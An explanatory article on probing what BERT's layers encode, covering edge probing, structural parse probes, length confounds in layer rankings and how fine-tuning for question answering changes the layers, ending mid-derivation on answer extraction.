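BERT is pre-trained without labels for nouns, subjects or place names, but probes can read all of these from its hidden states, some in earlier layers than others. The best-known study of where they appear is *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, in which Tenney and colleagues ran edge probes on eight labelling tasks. Engineers used to build language software as a pipeline in which one program tagged parts of speech, another used the tags to parse the sentence, and further programs found names, worked out who did what to whom, and linked pronouns to nouns. Tenney and colleagues asked whether BERT's layers follow a similar order. Fine-tuning for question answering starts from these layers, so researchers need to know what they encoded beforehand to tell what the training changed.

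### Eight labelling tasks

The table shows what the edge probe has to label in each task. Most of the examples use an invented sentence, "A teacher in Leeds gave Anna detention because she was late".

| Task | Marked words | Correct label |
|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | *gave* | verb, past tense |
| Constituents | *in Leeds* | prepositional phrase |
| Dependencies | *teacher*, *gave* | nominal subject |
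| Entities | *Leeds* | GPE (a city, state or country) |
| Semantic roles | *gave*, *a teacher in Leeds* | ARG0 (the one who acts) |
| Coreference | *Anna*, *she* | same person |
| Semantic proto-roles | *gave*, *a teacher in Leeds* | acts on purpose, is aware of acting |
| Relations | *lateness*, *detention*, in "lateness led to detention" | cause and effect |

Dependencies and semantic roles are easy to confuse. In "Anna was given detention by a teacher", *Anna* is the grammatical subject, but the teacher is the one who acts. Proto-roles replace the single role label with a list of yes-or-no properties.

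### Two measures of depth

Tenney and colleagues placed each task in the network in two ways. For the first measure, called scalar mixing, they gave the probe a weighted sum of all the layers instead of a single one. If *L* is the number of encoder blocks, the probe's input for token *i* is

$$m_i = \gamma \sum_{\ell=0}^{L} s_\ell\, h_i^{\ell}, \qquad s = \mathrm{softmax}(a)$$

The probe learns the numbers *a* and the overall scale γ along with its other weights, while BERT stays frozen. The weights $s_\ell$ add up to 1, and a large $s_\ell$ means that the trained probe draws heavily on layer ℓ. Their centre of gravity is the average layer under these weights:

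$$E_s = \sum_{\ell=0}^{L} \ell\, s_\ell$$

The other measure, cumulative scoring, takes a whole series of probes. Probe $P_0$ has access to layer 0 only, $P_1$ to a mix of layers 0 and 1, and so on until $P_L$ has access to everything. In BERT-large, that makes 25 probes for each task. The gain from layer ℓ is the amount by which the score rises when that layer joins the mix, and the expected layer is the average layer weighted by these gains:

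$$\Delta_\ell = \mathrm{Score}(P_\ell) - \mathrm{Score}(P_{\ell-1}), \qquad E_\Delta = \frac{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \ell\, \Delta_\ell}{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \Delta_\ell}$$

Here are both calculations for an invented network with four blocks:

| Layer | Score with all layers up to this one | Gain | Weight in the full mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | – | 0.05 |
| 1 | 80 | 20 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 86 | 6 | 0.20 |
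| 3 | 90 | 4 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 90 | 0 | 0.20 |

The expected layer is (1 × 20 + 2 × 6 + 3 × 4 + 4 × 0) / 30 ≈ 1.5, and the centre of gravity is 0.10 + 0.40 + 1.35 + 0.80 = 2.65. They differ because the first measures where the score improves as layers are added, and the second measures which layers the full probe weights most. Layer 1 brings the largest gain because it is the first layer with any context, and a little context is enough to resolve most of the easy cases. The full probe gives the most weight to layer 3, where the easy cases and some hard ones can be resolved.

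Tenney and colleagues found something similar in BERT-large. The largest gains for many tasks came in layers 1 to 7, whereas the mixing weights were concentrated in layers 9 to 20. They attribute the early gains to shortcuts. For example, a probe that labels city names as places will usually be right, and only the remaining examples need more processing. Where the weights were highly concentrated, the largest ones fell on or just after the last layers that still improved the score. Saying that BERT handles a task "at layer 5" therefore means little without naming the measure.

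Both measures are averages, and they can hide what they average over. If half of a task's gain came from layer 1 and half from layer 11, its expected layer would be 6, where nothing had happened. Mixing weights have a further weakness. Because of the residual connections, neighbouring layers resemble each other, so the probe can shift weight from one to the next at little cost to its score. Tenney and colleagues therefore also report how far the weights and the gains depart from an even spread, as a Kullback–Leibler divergence. For the weights it is

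$$K(s) = \sum_{\ell=0}^{L} s_\ell \log\big((L+1)\, s_\ell\big)$$

It equals 0 when all layers have the same weight. In the invented network it is 0.33 bits, while a probe that relied on a single layer would reach 2.32 bits.

### The order that Tenney and colleagues found

Part of speech came first, followed by constituents, dependencies, semantic roles and coreference. The paper's abstract also places entities between parsing and semantic roles. Grammatical information was concentrated in fewer layers than information about meaning. For proto-roles and relations between nouns, the mixing weights were close to uniform, and the score kept improving through nearly all the layers. For entities, the probe got many examples right from layer 1 onwards and the rest gradually over the later layers.

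Tenney and colleagues leave open whether BERT has trouble representing these more semantic properties or whether such properties are harder to localise in any network. In either case, the information for two of the semantic tasks is spread nearly evenly across the layers, which puts its average position near the middle. "Meaning is in the upper layers" is therefore a poor summary of what they found.

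The expected layer counts only improvement over layer 0, where a probe can already identify the part of speech of almost nine words in ten. An early expected layer for part of speech therefore describes only the last few points of accuracy, mostly on words such as *smoked* or *punishments*, whose neighbours help to determine the tag.

### "He smoked toronto"

Tenney and colleagues followed the predictions of the cumulative probes for BERT-base from layer to layer on individual sentences, because averages over thousands of examples don't show what happens in a single one. One of the sentences begins "he smoked toronto in the playoffs with six hits", where *toronto* is a baseball team and *smoked* is slang for beat badly.

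When the entity probe uses only the lowest layers, it labels *toronto* as a GPE, here the city. The semantic-role probe settles on ARG1, the thing acted upon, by layer 2 or 3. The entity prediction then changes from GPE to organisation in layers 3 to 7, according to the layer numbers on Tenney and colleagues' conference poster. A classical pipeline labelled names before roles and never revised the name labels. Tenney and colleagues conclude that BERT revises low-level decisions using higher-level information. In this example, *toronto* is unlikely to be a city if it is the thing that someone smoked.

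Another sentence begins "china today blacked out a cnn interview", where *China Today* is a broadcaster. The probes first label *today* as an ordinary noun and a date. The part-of-speech prediction changes to proper noun in layers 3 to 5, and the entity prediction changes from date to organisation in layers 4 to 5. The role probe begins to give weight to ARG0, the one who acts, only in layers 6 to 9. The corrections in this sentence do follow the classical order, although the probes for all three tasks started with the wrong reading.

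Tenney and colleagues trained the role probe and the entity probe separately, and a change in the entity probe's output after a change in the role probe's doesn't establish that the network used the role to work out the type. A simpler possibility is that the role comes first because the evidence for it is closer. A noun directly after a verb like *smoked* is nearly always the thing acted upon, so the probe needs only the neighbouring word to assign ARG1. To recognise a team, the network has to use *playoffs* and *hits*, which are further away.

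### Parse trees as distances

An edge probe is given its spans, so it doesn't have to identify which words belong together. In *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, Hewitt and Manning (2019) set a harder test by asking whether a layer's geometry contains the whole parse tree.

In a dependency tree, every word except the root is attached to one other word, its head. The distance between two words is the number of links on the path between them. *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, an article that accompanies the paper, uses the sentence "The chef who ran to the store was out of food". *Store* and *was* are adjacent in the sentence but four links apart in the tree (*store–to–ran–chef–was*). *Chef* is six words away from *was* but only one link away in the tree. A reader who followed the word order instead of the tree could think that the store was out of food.

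The structural probe consists of one matrix *B*, which it applies to the difference between two hidden states:

$$d_B(h_i, h_j)^2 = \big(B(h_i - h_j)\big)^{\top}\big(B(h_i - h_j)\big)$$

Training adjusts *B* until these squared distances are as close as possible to the tree distances $d_T$ in hand-parsed sentences. With $|s|$ for the number of words in sentence *s*, the objective is

$$\min_B \sum_{s} \frac{1}{|s|^2} \sum_{i,j} \left| d_T(w_i, w_j) - d_B(h_i, h_j)^2 \right|$$

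Hewitt and Manning chose squared distances because they worked better in practice, and geometry suggests a reason. Suppose *B* sends *was* to (0, 0, 0, 0), *chef* to (1, 0, 0, 0), *ran* to (1, 1, 0, 0), *to* to (1, 1, 1, 0) and *store* to (1, 1, 1, 1). Every link is then at right angles to the others, so by Pythagoras the squared distance between any two words is the number of links between them. Between *store* and *was*, it is 4. Plain distances can't all match the number of links once a word has three neighbours in the tree. Each neighbour would have to be 1 away from that word and 2 away from the other neighbours, so every pair of neighbours would have to lie on exactly opposite sides of the word, which is impossible with three points.

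The distances don't show which of two linked words is the head, so Hewitt and Manning trained another matrix to make the squared length of each transformed vector, $\lVert Bh_i\rVert^2$, match the word's depth in the tree. The root should have the shortest vector, and the deeper of two linked words depends on the other.

To score the distance probe, Hewitt and Manning linked the words of each test sentence into the tree with the smallest total predicted distance, then calculated the percentage of its links that also occur in the correct tree, ignoring direction. This is the undirected unlabelled attachment score (UUAS). The last column of the table gives the percentage of sentences in which the depth probe found the root. The layer numbers are Hewitt and Manning's own, and if they count BERT's blocks from 0, their layer 7 is layer 8 here.

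| Input | UUAS | Root found |
|---|---|---|
| Each word linked to the next, no probe | 48.9 | 2.9 |
| ELMo's word embeddings | 26.8 | 54.3 |
| The same, averaged with nearby words | 51.7 | 54.3 |
| The same, under one layer with random weights | 59.8 | 64.4 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0 | 86.5 |
| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.8 | 88.0 |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5 | 89.4 |
| BERT-large, layer 16 | 81.7 | 90.1 |

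The low scores at the top of the table suggest that the probe cannot learn to parse by itself. If it could, it would have done so on any informative vectors, but on the embeddings and their averages it did little or no better than a chain of neighbouring words. A layer with random weights helps, as it did in the experiments of Voita and Titov, but still scores 20 points below BERT-base. All these baselines use ELMo's embeddings, and none is a BERT with random weights, so exactly how much of BERT's score comes from its training remains unknown.

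The matrix *B* can also map the hidden state to far fewer dimensions. Mapping to more than 64 or 128 brought no further gain in either BERT or ELMo. The tree therefore takes up a modest part of the 768 or 1,024 available dimensions, which leaves plenty of room for other information in the same layer.

The companion article tries the idea on four sentences with a singular subject and a growing number of plural nouns between it and the verb. The trees that the probe extracted from BERT-large weren't correct, and in some places *the* was attached to a verb. But the subject and verb stayed close together in all four sentences, and mostly did even when the verb was wrongly plural. So the model may not simply be pairing the verb with a noun of the same number, though four sentences are too few to test this properly.

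These best layers are deeper than the cumulative scores would suggest. In BERT-large, scores on many edge-probing tasks rise most in layers 1 to 7, while the parse tree is clearest at layer 15 or 16. Much of the difference comes from the tasks themselves. Many dependency labels can be guessed from the two words alone, such as *the* and *store*, but a complete tree requires the right distance between every pair of words in the sentence. The mixing weights are concentrated in layers 9 to 20, which agrees better with the structural probe than the cumulative scores do.

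How much of the tree can be recovered also depends on the method used to read it. *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser* (2020) compared the structural probe with a more traditional parser with equally few learned weights. The parser had the higher UUAS in seven of nine languages, by 11.1 points in English, although the structural probe scored better on a second measure. The UUAS figures in the table therefore understate how many links a small classifier can recover. The structural probe still has the advantage that its success supports a definite claim about the shape of the vector space.

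### When the examples differ in length

The ordering of the eight tasks has a weakness that comes from their datasets rather than from the probes. The relevant words are much further apart in some datasets than in others. A noun phrase may be two words long, while a pronoun may refer to something a whole clause away. If information needs more layers to pass between distant words, coreference will seem to be encoded in later layers even if the network processes it in the same way as everything else.

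Slobodkin, Choshen and Abend (2021), in *Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First*, measured this effect on BERT-base with all of the eight tasks except part of speech. They defined context length as the distance from the first to the last marked token. For a single span, this is the span's length, and for a pair, it is the distance from the start of the earlier span to the end of the later one. In a first experiment, they calculated the expected layer from short examples only, then added progressively longer ones. The expected layer rose as they did so for coreference, semantic roles, dependencies and relations between nouns.

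They then sorted the test examples into ranges of 0–2, 3–5, 6–8 and 9 or more, and calculated an expected layer for each range. Within every range, dependencies had a lower expected layer than entities. But with dependency examples of length 9 or more and entity examples of length 3–5, dependencies came out higher. Statisticians know this reversal as Simpson's paradox, and invented numbers show how it comes about:

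| Task | Expected layer, short examples | Expected layer, long examples | Share of long examples | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependencies | 3 | 7 | 75% | 6 |
| Entities | 4 | 8 | 25% | 5 |

Dependencies are one layer lower than entities in both short and long examples. If short and long examples contribute equally to the gains, dependencies are still one layer higher overall, because most dependency examples are long.

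To remove the distortion, Slobodkin and colleagues used the natural direct effect, a quantity from the theory of causal inference. It compares two tasks $t_1$ and $t_2$ while giving both the length distribution of $t_1$:

$$\mathrm{NDE}_{t_1 \to t_2} = \sum_{c} \big( E_\Delta[t_2, c] - E_\Delta[t_1, c] \big)\, P(c \mid t_1)$$

Here *c* runs over the ranges of context length. With the invented numbers, and dependencies as $t_1$, the corrected difference is 0.25 × (4 − 3) + 0.75 × (8 − 7) = 1, whereas the uncorrected difference was 5 − 6 = −1. In the real data the correction was often large. For one pair of tasks, the difference grew more than fiftyfold, a change of 1.24 layers. For another it shrank by 86%, or 0.73 layers, and in some pairs the order of the two tasks reversed.

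Each task thus has a range of expected layers, depending on which lengths its dataset contains. Slobodkin and colleagues combined these ranges and obtained 196 different rankings of the seven tasks. They reproduced the original measurements but dispute the conclusion that the kind of task (lexical, syntactic or semantic) determines the layer.

Varying the example lengths can produce 196 different orders of the seven tasks, about 4% of the 5,040 possible. Many of the 196 require extreme datasets, in which one task has only short examples and another only long ones. Comparing the tasks at equal length is more informative, and it supports the original finding more than the figure of 196 does. In every length range, constituents had a lower expected layer than semantic roles, and dependencies had a lower one than entities. The abstract of Tenney and colleagues also puts dependencies before entities,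 an order that uncorrected data can reverse.

Other parts of the ranking are unreliable. Proto-roles and relations between nouns can change places, and the gap between semantic roles and coreference can be notable or negligible. Readers of the original paper can still accept the broad tendency for a sentence's grammatical structure to become readable somewhat earlier than the roles and references that depend on it. They should not rely on the order of two neighbouring tasks, especially when the tasks are less than a layer apart.

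Slobodkin and colleagues' correction has limits. They calculate context length from the marked words only. *Toronto* in the baseball sentence has a context length of 0, although a reader needs *playoffs* or *hits* later in the sentence to recognise it as a team. For entities in particular, the measure reflects the length of the name more than how much of the sentence the network needs. To save computation, they also trained each probe on examples of all lengths and separated them only for testing, so a probe may do badly on long examples simply because it saw few of them in training. Tasks also differ in ways other than length, such as the number of labels and how well the words themselves predict the label.

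### Layers or tokens?

Niu, Lu and Penn (2022) raise a more general doubt in *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?* They re-examined the evidence that BERT's layers divide into surface features, grammar and meaning, and judged it inconclusive. Their probe, GridLoc, takes account of a token's position as well as the layer, and they also compared random seeds and stages of the probe's training. They found stronger regularities across these factors than in depth alone, and they argue that layers may be the wrong unit for explaining how BERT works. Their findings weaken the picture of a network that completes one linguistic task before it starts the next, though they don't refute the average tendency in the expected layers.

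Position matters because a word's properties can also be encoded in the hidden states of other words. In *Spying on your neighbors*, Klafka and Ettinger (2020) built five-word sentences such as "The lawyer questioned the judge" and tried to read the properties of one word from the hidden state of another, in the last layer of pre-trained BERT-base. For each property they generated 4,000 training sentences and 1,000 test sentences, and chose the words so that the probe could not infer the property from fixed word vectors. When the probe had to tell whether the subject was singular or plural, for example, all verbs were in the past tense, because *questioned* has the same form after *lawyer* and *lawyers*.

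The probe predicted with high accuracy whether the subject was singular or plural and whether it was animate from any of the five tokens, even *the*, though accuracy was somewhat lower from the object noun. It predicted the subject's gender almost perfectly from the subject itself, but with only about 75% accuracy from the other tokens, where chance is 50%. The second-to-last layer showed the same pattern.

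Cumulative scoring cannot show whether information persists into later layers. Each probe keeps access to all the lower layers, so the score would not fall if a property were readable in layer 3 and gone by layer 12. The expected layer therefore shows roughly where information becomes available, but not how long it remains. Klafka and Ettinger's results indicate that at least some simple grammatical information is still present, spread over several tokens, at layer 12, where fine-tuning attaches the span head.

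## What do the layers encode once BERT is fine-tuned for question answering?

Pre-trained BERT already encodes grammar, names and references to some degree. To see how fine-tuning affects this information, van Aken and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on three question-answering datasets, probed every layer, and ran the same probes on the pre-trained models. They also plotted each layer's hidden states for individual examples. They concluded that BERT goes through four phases: grouping words by topic, linking entities to their mentions and attributes, matching the question with the relevant sentences, and separating the answer from the other tokens. The evidence is much stronger for some of these phases than for others.

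### Three datasets, two sizes of BERT

Van Aken and colleagues used BERT-base for SQuAD and bAbI. They used BERT-large for HotpotQA because BERT-base did not produce adequate results, according to *VisBERT* (van Aken, Winter and colleagues, 2020), a short paper on their visualisation tool. They trained each model for five passes through the data, tested it on the development set every 1,000 steps, and kept the best version.

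Two of the datasets needed changes. HotpotQA passages average 900 words, too long for the 512-token limit, so van Aken and colleagues cut the distracting sentences by a factor of 2.7. They also dropped the 7% of questions with a yes-or-no answer, which the span head cannot produce. A second, easier setting used only the supporting facts as the passage. In bAbI, the answer does not always occur in the text, so for span prediction they appended all possible answers to the end of the passage.

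| Dataset | Model | Score | Baseline from earlier work |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | BERT-base | 87.9 | 77.2 |
| bAbI | BERT-base | 93.4 | 42.0 |
| HotpotQA with distracting sentences | BERT-large | 56.8 | 66.0 |
| HotpotQA, supporting facts only | BERT-large | 80.4 | 66.0 |

The SQuAD score is close to the 88.5 that Devlin and colleagues reported for BERT-base. When van Aken and colleagues trained one model on all twenty bAbI tasks, most of its errors came from two tasks about positions and directions. On HotpotQA with distracting sentences, BERT-large did worse than the older baseline. This comparison is rough because the same baseline figure is used with and without distracting sentences, but BERT-large's scores in the two settings differ by almost 24 points, which suggests that it had trouble finding the relevant sentences. If van Aken and colleagues probed the model trained with distracting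 sentences, the HotpotQA curves come from a model that often failed at its task. They don't say outright that they probed this model, but they use the probing results to explain its low score.

### Five probes

Van Aken and colleagues took three of the probes from the edge-probing tasks of Tenney and colleagues and added two that relate directly to question answering.

| Probe | What it has to predict | Source of the labels |
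|---|---|---|
| Named entities | which of 18 categories a name belongs to (*Ireland*: a country) | OntoNotes, a hand-annotated text collection |
| Coreference | whether two mentions refer to the same thing (*detention* and *it*) | OntoNotes, with added negative pairs |
| Relations | which of nine directed relations connects two nouns | SemEval 2010, sentences from the web |
| Question type | what kind of answer a question asks for | questions from a 2001 evaluation of search systems |
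| Supporting facts | whether a sentence is needed to answer the question | SQuAD, HotpotQA and bAbI, with a separate probe for each |

The question types fall into six broad groups: abbreviation, entity, description, human, location and numeric value. Van Aken and colleagues report 500 finer types, which looks like a slip, since the usual scheme has 50 and the test set has 500 questions. With 50 types, the average type has only ten test questions, so classifying one or two questions of a rare type correctly can noticeably change macro F1, the measure they use for all five probes.

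All five use the edge probe's pooling step and two-layer network. The classifier receives the output of one layer at a time, so its score can fall where information becomes harder to extract, unlike the cumulative scores of Tenney and colleagues. Because the classifier is not linear, a high score doesn't show that the span head could extract the property from the same layer.

Only the supporting-fact probe uses hidden states that the model computed from a question together with a passage. For the other four, van Aken and colleagues ran sentences or questions from other collections through the model by themselves. The SQuAD model was fine-tuned only on question-passage pairs, not on inputs like these. The curves therefore show how well its layers represent names and references in ordinary sentences. They don't show whether the layers represent *Ireland* in the same way when the model is answering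 the question about a common punishment.

### Where each curve rises and falls

Van Aken and colleagues published the results as curves, without a table of values. Their text and captions describe these shapes:

| Property | BERT-base, fine-tuned on SQuAD or bAbI | BERT-large, fine-tuned on HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|
| Named entities | rises first, close to the pre-trained curve | close to the pre-trained curve, then falls in the last layers |
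| Coreference | peaks later than entities, close to the pre-trained curve | close to the pre-trained curve, then falls in the last layers |
| Relations | peaks later than entities, close to the pre-trained curve | mostly close to the pre-trained curve |
| Question type | SQuAD: above the pre-trained curve from layer 5; bAbI: below it | readable in earlier layers, no gain from fine-tuning |
| Supporting facts | rises from layer to layer, highest near the end | majority class only in the first five layers, never high |

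If the curves count layers from 0, as the plots of single examples do, "from layer 5" means from layer 6 here.

The late fall in the HotpotQA model may occur because the training loss doesn't reward the last blocks for keeping the type of a name readable. Van Aken and colleagues accordingly see the last layers as largely specific to the task. Their colour map of the results shows that the layers for different properties overlap widely. Because they normalised its values, the map shows where a property peaks but not how much the probe gains across the layers.

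The data may partly explain the order of the first three properties. Ray Choudhury and Kalra (2023), in *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets*, measured the share of test items that a classifier could solve purely by remembering its training data, because the same item occurs there with only one label. The share was 70.5% for entities in OntoNotes, 36.6% for coreference and 3.4% for the SemEval relations. A probe can label *Ireland* as a country just by recognising the word, and the lowest layers contain enough information for that. Very few relations can be solved from memory, so accuracy on them rises only once the layers contain information about the sentence. Entities would then appear before relations even if BERT processed both at the same depth.

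Van Aken and colleagues did not include a comparison with random weights, so their results don't show how much of each curve depends on training. Ray Choudhury and Kalra made this comparison for the last layer of BERT-base and a related model. They removed the items that could be solved from memory and measured how far accuracy dropped. In 11 of 17 datasets, it dropped further with the random encoder than with the trained one, and in 8 of these the drop was more than twice as large. So pre-training does put information about context into the layers, and standard test sets understate how much.

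Overall probing scores can hide changes due to fine-tuning. According to *Can Edge Probing Tests Reveal Linguistic Knowledge in QA Models?* (Ray Choudhury, Bhutani and Augenstein, 2021), 78.3% of the pairs in the OntoNotes coreference data are negative, so a probe can reach that accuracy by always predicting "no". The paper's best question-answering model for coreference beat pre-trained BERT by only 1.9 points in overall accuracy, but by 13.3 points on pairs that do refer to the same thing. On negative pairs, it did slightly worse. Macro F1 is less vulnerable to this problem, since a probe that always predicts "no" would score only 0.44. Still, the near-identical coreference curves of van Aken and colleagues are weak evidence that fine-tuning doesn't change how BERT encodes coreference.

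### Question type

The SQuAD model's advantage in identifying question type is the clearest effect of fine-tuning in the study. A system that has recognised the type of answer a question needs can ignore most of the passage. For "What is a common punishment in the UK and Ireland?", it can rule out dates, people and places. *Who* or *when* is often enough to identify the type, but *what* is not, so the model also has to take *punishment* into account.

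Even a probe on layer 0 could use words like *who*, because van Aken and colleagues gave it the whole question. A probe's score therefore shows little about what the blocks have computed. Comparing the scores for the SQuAD model and pre-trained BERT is more informative, because at each layer the two probes have the same architecture, questions and labels. If the SQuAD model's probe scores higher, the advantage must come from a difference between the hidden states, unless it is chance. Van Aken and colleagues describe no repeated training runs, but a probe's starting weights are unlikely to explain an advantage that begins in the fifth layer and persists to the top.

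Fine-tuning on bAbI had the opposite effect. Its puzzles follow a few fixed patterns, and van Aken and colleagues suggest that the model can spot candidate answers by sentence structure and recurring words, without classifying the question. If every question in a task has the form "What is … afraid of?", the question type carries no information. Both models started from the same BERT-base, and only the one trained on SQuAD, where questions vary in type, became better at distinguishing them, so the improvement is less likely to be a side effect of further training in general.

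For HotpotQA, where questions also vary, the fine-tuned model showed no advantage over the pre-trained one. Van Aken and colleagues conclude that BERT-large acquires the ability in pre-training, since both versions solve the task in earlier layers. That may be right, but the HotpotQA model differs from the SQuAD model in size, dataset and how well it learned its task. Testing a BERT-large fine-tuned on SQuAD would have shown which of these differences matters.

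*A Pairwise Probe for Understanding BERT Fine-Tuning on Machine Reading Comprehension* provides independent support, using no trained probes for most of its tests. It takes a pair of expressions that belong together, such as *when* in a question and the date that answers it, and calculates the percentage of other words in the passage that are less similar to the question word than its true partner is in a given layer. If the date is more similar to *when* than 45 of 50 other words are, the score is 90%. In BERT-base, fine-tuning on Natural Questions left the scores of the first five layers almost unchanged. In later layers, the fine-tuned model scored higher on answer type than the model without fine-tuning, which agrees well with the question-type curve.

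The fine-tuned model also did better at coreference, where van Aken and colleagues had found hardly any difference. The pairwise test uses only pronouns that appear in the sentence containing the answer and refer to something named in the question. The model also receives the question and passage together, as it does when answering questions. OntoNotes sentences meet neither condition. Fine-tuning may well improve only the links that help answer a question, in which case a probe on unrelated sentences would miss most of the improvement.

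### Supporting facts

The supporting-fact probe predicts from a sentence's hidden states whether that sentence matters to the question. In the SQuAD and bAbI models, its score rises from layer to layer and is highest near the end. Van Aken and colleagues take this as evidence that BERT, like older question-answering systems, filters the passage for relevant parts. However, a probe could get the same result in several other ways.

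One is word overlap. Seven of the ten different words in the "detention" question also occur in the first sentence of the passage, which contains the answer, compared with three in the second sentence and four in the third. Attention can compare words in the question and passage from the first block on, so a later layer may contain little more than a count of matches. Ray Choudhury and colleagues tested a shortcut on SQuAD that picks the sentence sharing the most words with the question, then picks a name of the right type from it. It answered at least 21% of the questions. The shortcut can find the right sentence but pick the wrong name, so overlap alone probably identifies the supporting fact more often than that. Van Aken and colleagues don't report a word-overlap baseline.

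Position is another possible cue. Ray Choudhury and Kalra cite earlier work that found that the answer to many SQuAD and HotpotQA questions is in the first sentence of the passage, which is also where *detention* first occurs. Information about position is available to a probe. In one of van Aken and colleagues' plots of the SQuAD model, tokens still cluster by sentence at layer 7 (by their numbering), although BERT adds the position embeddings only once, before the first block. Without a control for position, nobody can tell how much of the curve comes from relevance.

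Near the top of the network, the probe may be detecting the answer itself. In SQuAD, the supporting fact is defined as the sentence that contains the answer, and by the last layers the model has marked the answer token for the span head. A probe that pools a whole sentence with learned weights can use that mark to label the sentence, whether or not the model ever represented the sentence as relevant. This would explain why the curve rises through the last layer. The overlap also makes SQuAD a poor dataset for testing whether the model finds the relevant sentence separately from the answer.

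The bAbI puzzles are better suited to testing whether the probe recognises supporting facts or only the answer within them. "What is Emily afraid of?" has two supporting facts, "Emily is a wolf" and "Wolves are afraid of cats", and only the second contains the answer. If the probe also recognised the first, the model's marking of *cats* as the answer could not explain it. Separate scores for facts with and without the answer would show whether it does, but van Aken and colleagues give a single curve for both.

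Van Aken and colleagues mention in a footnote that on HotpotQA the probe predicted only the majority class in the first five layers. They call the resulting accuracy decent, although a probe that gives every sentence the same label has a macro F1 below 0.5. The score improves in later layers but does not become high, and the difference from pre-trained BERT is smaller than for the other models. Van Aken and colleagues infer that the model answers badly because it cannot identify the right sentences. Its big gain when given only the supporting facts is consistent with this, although that setting also shortens the passage. The probe could also have failed because the two facts often come from different documents, and a vector pooled from one sentence may not encode that the sentence forms a pair with another.

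None of the five probes had a control task. Ray Choudhury and colleagues argue that probes with two labels, such as coreference, can't have one, because it would merely swap the labels and leave the problem unchanged. But one could give each pair of words its own random label, as Hewitt and Liang did for single words, so that some pairs keep their label and others change. For supporting facts, a control would have to target word overlap or position instead.

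### How the pictures came about

The evidence for the four phases is mainly plots of single examples. Van Aken and colleagues randomly selected test questions, both correctly and wrongly answered, removed the padding (filler tokens that bring short inputs up to a fixed length), and collected the hidden states of all remaining tokens at every layer. To plot these states, they reduced them from 768 or 1,024 dimensions to two using principal component analysis (PCA), which produced the most distinct clusters of the three methods they tried.

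PCA looks for the directions in which the tokens differ most. For *T* tokens at layer *n*, with $\bar h$ as their average hidden state, it computes the covariance matrix

$$C = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{i=1}^{T} (h_i^n - \bar h)(h_i^n - \bar h)^{\top}$$

The eigenvector of *C* with the largest eigenvalue, $u_1$, is the direction of greatest variance, and $u_2$ is the direction of greatest variance at right angles to it. Each token then gets two coordinates:

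$$p_i = \big(u_1 \cdot (h_i^n - \bar h),\; u_2 \cdot (h_i^n - \bar h)\big)$$

Van Aken and colleagues' VisBERT tool fits these directions separately for each example and layer. If *detention* moves from left to right between two plots, the movement is meaningless because the axes have changed. Readers can interpret only the groups within a plot, and only with care, because two tokens that coincide in the plot may be far apart in the other 766 dimensions of BERT-base.

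To guard against this, van Aken and colleagues also clustered the full vectors with k-means. The method places *k* centres among the tokens, assigns each token to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the mean of its tokens, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. It thereby searches for groups $G_1, \ldots, G_k$ with centres $\mu_c$ that make the squared distances within groups small:

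$$\min_{G_1, \ldots, G_k} \sum_{c=1}^{k} \sum_{i \in G_c} \lVert h_i^n - \mu_c \rVert^2$$

The k-means groups corresponded with those in the PCA plots, but this check is limited. Van Aken and colleagues set *k* to the number of clusters they had seen in the same layer's plot, and k-means always returns *k* groups, even when the data has no clusters. Both methods also use squared distances, so the directions that vary most tend to dominate both the plot and the clustering. The agreement makes it less likely that the groups are artefacts of the projection, but it cannot confirm how many there are. Van Aken and colleagues also give no figure for how closely the two sets of groups match.

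### Four phases in two examples

The first phase, semantic clustering, appears in the second layer of the SQuAD and bAbI models. In the "detention" example, one cluster contains words about school and another contains words about countries. In the puzzle about Emily, names and animals form clusters. Van Aken and colleagues compare these vector spaces to those of word2vec, an older method that assigns each word a fixed vector and gives similar vectors to words used in similar contexts. The comparison makes sense because the second layer is only two blocks above the token embeddings. The clustering doesn't require fine-tuning, and van Aken and colleagues say that the early layers contain little task-specific information.

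In the middle layers, entities move closer to their mentions and attributes. For the "detention" question, van Aken and colleagues mark a cluster containing *detention*, *schools*, *countries* and the names of countries, which they interpret as a link between the practice and the places that use it. In the puzzle, *Emily*, *wolf* and *wolves* move close together. The probing results support this to the extent that coreference and relations become easier to detect up to the higher layers.

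A simpler explanation is that the model groups words by sentence and similarity, which would produce the same clusters even if it had not worked out any relation between the words. *Detention*, *schools*, *countries* and the country names all occur in the first sentence of the passage, and *Emily* and *wolf* both occur in "Emily is a wolf". *Wolves* could join *wolf* because the words are similar. Tokens of the SQuAD model also cluster by sentence in the middle layers, according to van Aken and colleagues' own plot. Distinguishing between the explanations would require examples in which an entity and its attribute are in different sentences.

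In the third phase, question tokens move into the same region as the tokens of the supporting facts. Most of the "detention" question forms a cluster with the first sentence of the passage, which word overlap would also predict. The puzzle is better evidence that the model does more than match words. Its question tokens cluster with "Wolves are afraid of cats", yet three other sentences also contain *afraid of*, among them "Sheep are afraid of wolves", and "Emily is a wolf" also shares two words with the question. Word overlap alone cannot pick out the right sentence, so the model may have connected Emily with wolves. But this is a single example, and the sentence again comes first in its passage, so position might play a part.

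The plots and the probes also give somewhat different timings. In the VisBERT paper, van Aken and colleagues place the matching in the third quarter of the layers (layers 7 to 9 in BERT-base), while the supporting-fact probe does best in the last layers. In their earlier paper, they acknowledge that some examples show the match in lower layers. If the probe picks up the marked answer in the top layers, as it could on SQuAD, the two observations are compatible. The matching would happen where the plots show it, and the later part of the probe's curve would belong to the fourth phase.

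In that last phase, answer extraction, most earlier clusters dissolve. *Detention* stands apart from the other tokens in the SQuAD example, and *cats* does in the puzzle. Sometimes other candidates separate as well. For SQuAD, training makes something like this almost unavoidable. Suppose the model gives the correct start token a probability of 0.9, and the other 383 positions of the input share the rest equally. The difference in start scores between the correct token and any other is then

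$$S \cdot (h_{\mathrm{answer}}^{12} - h_{\mathrm{other}}^{12}) = \ln(9 \times 383) \approx 8.1$$

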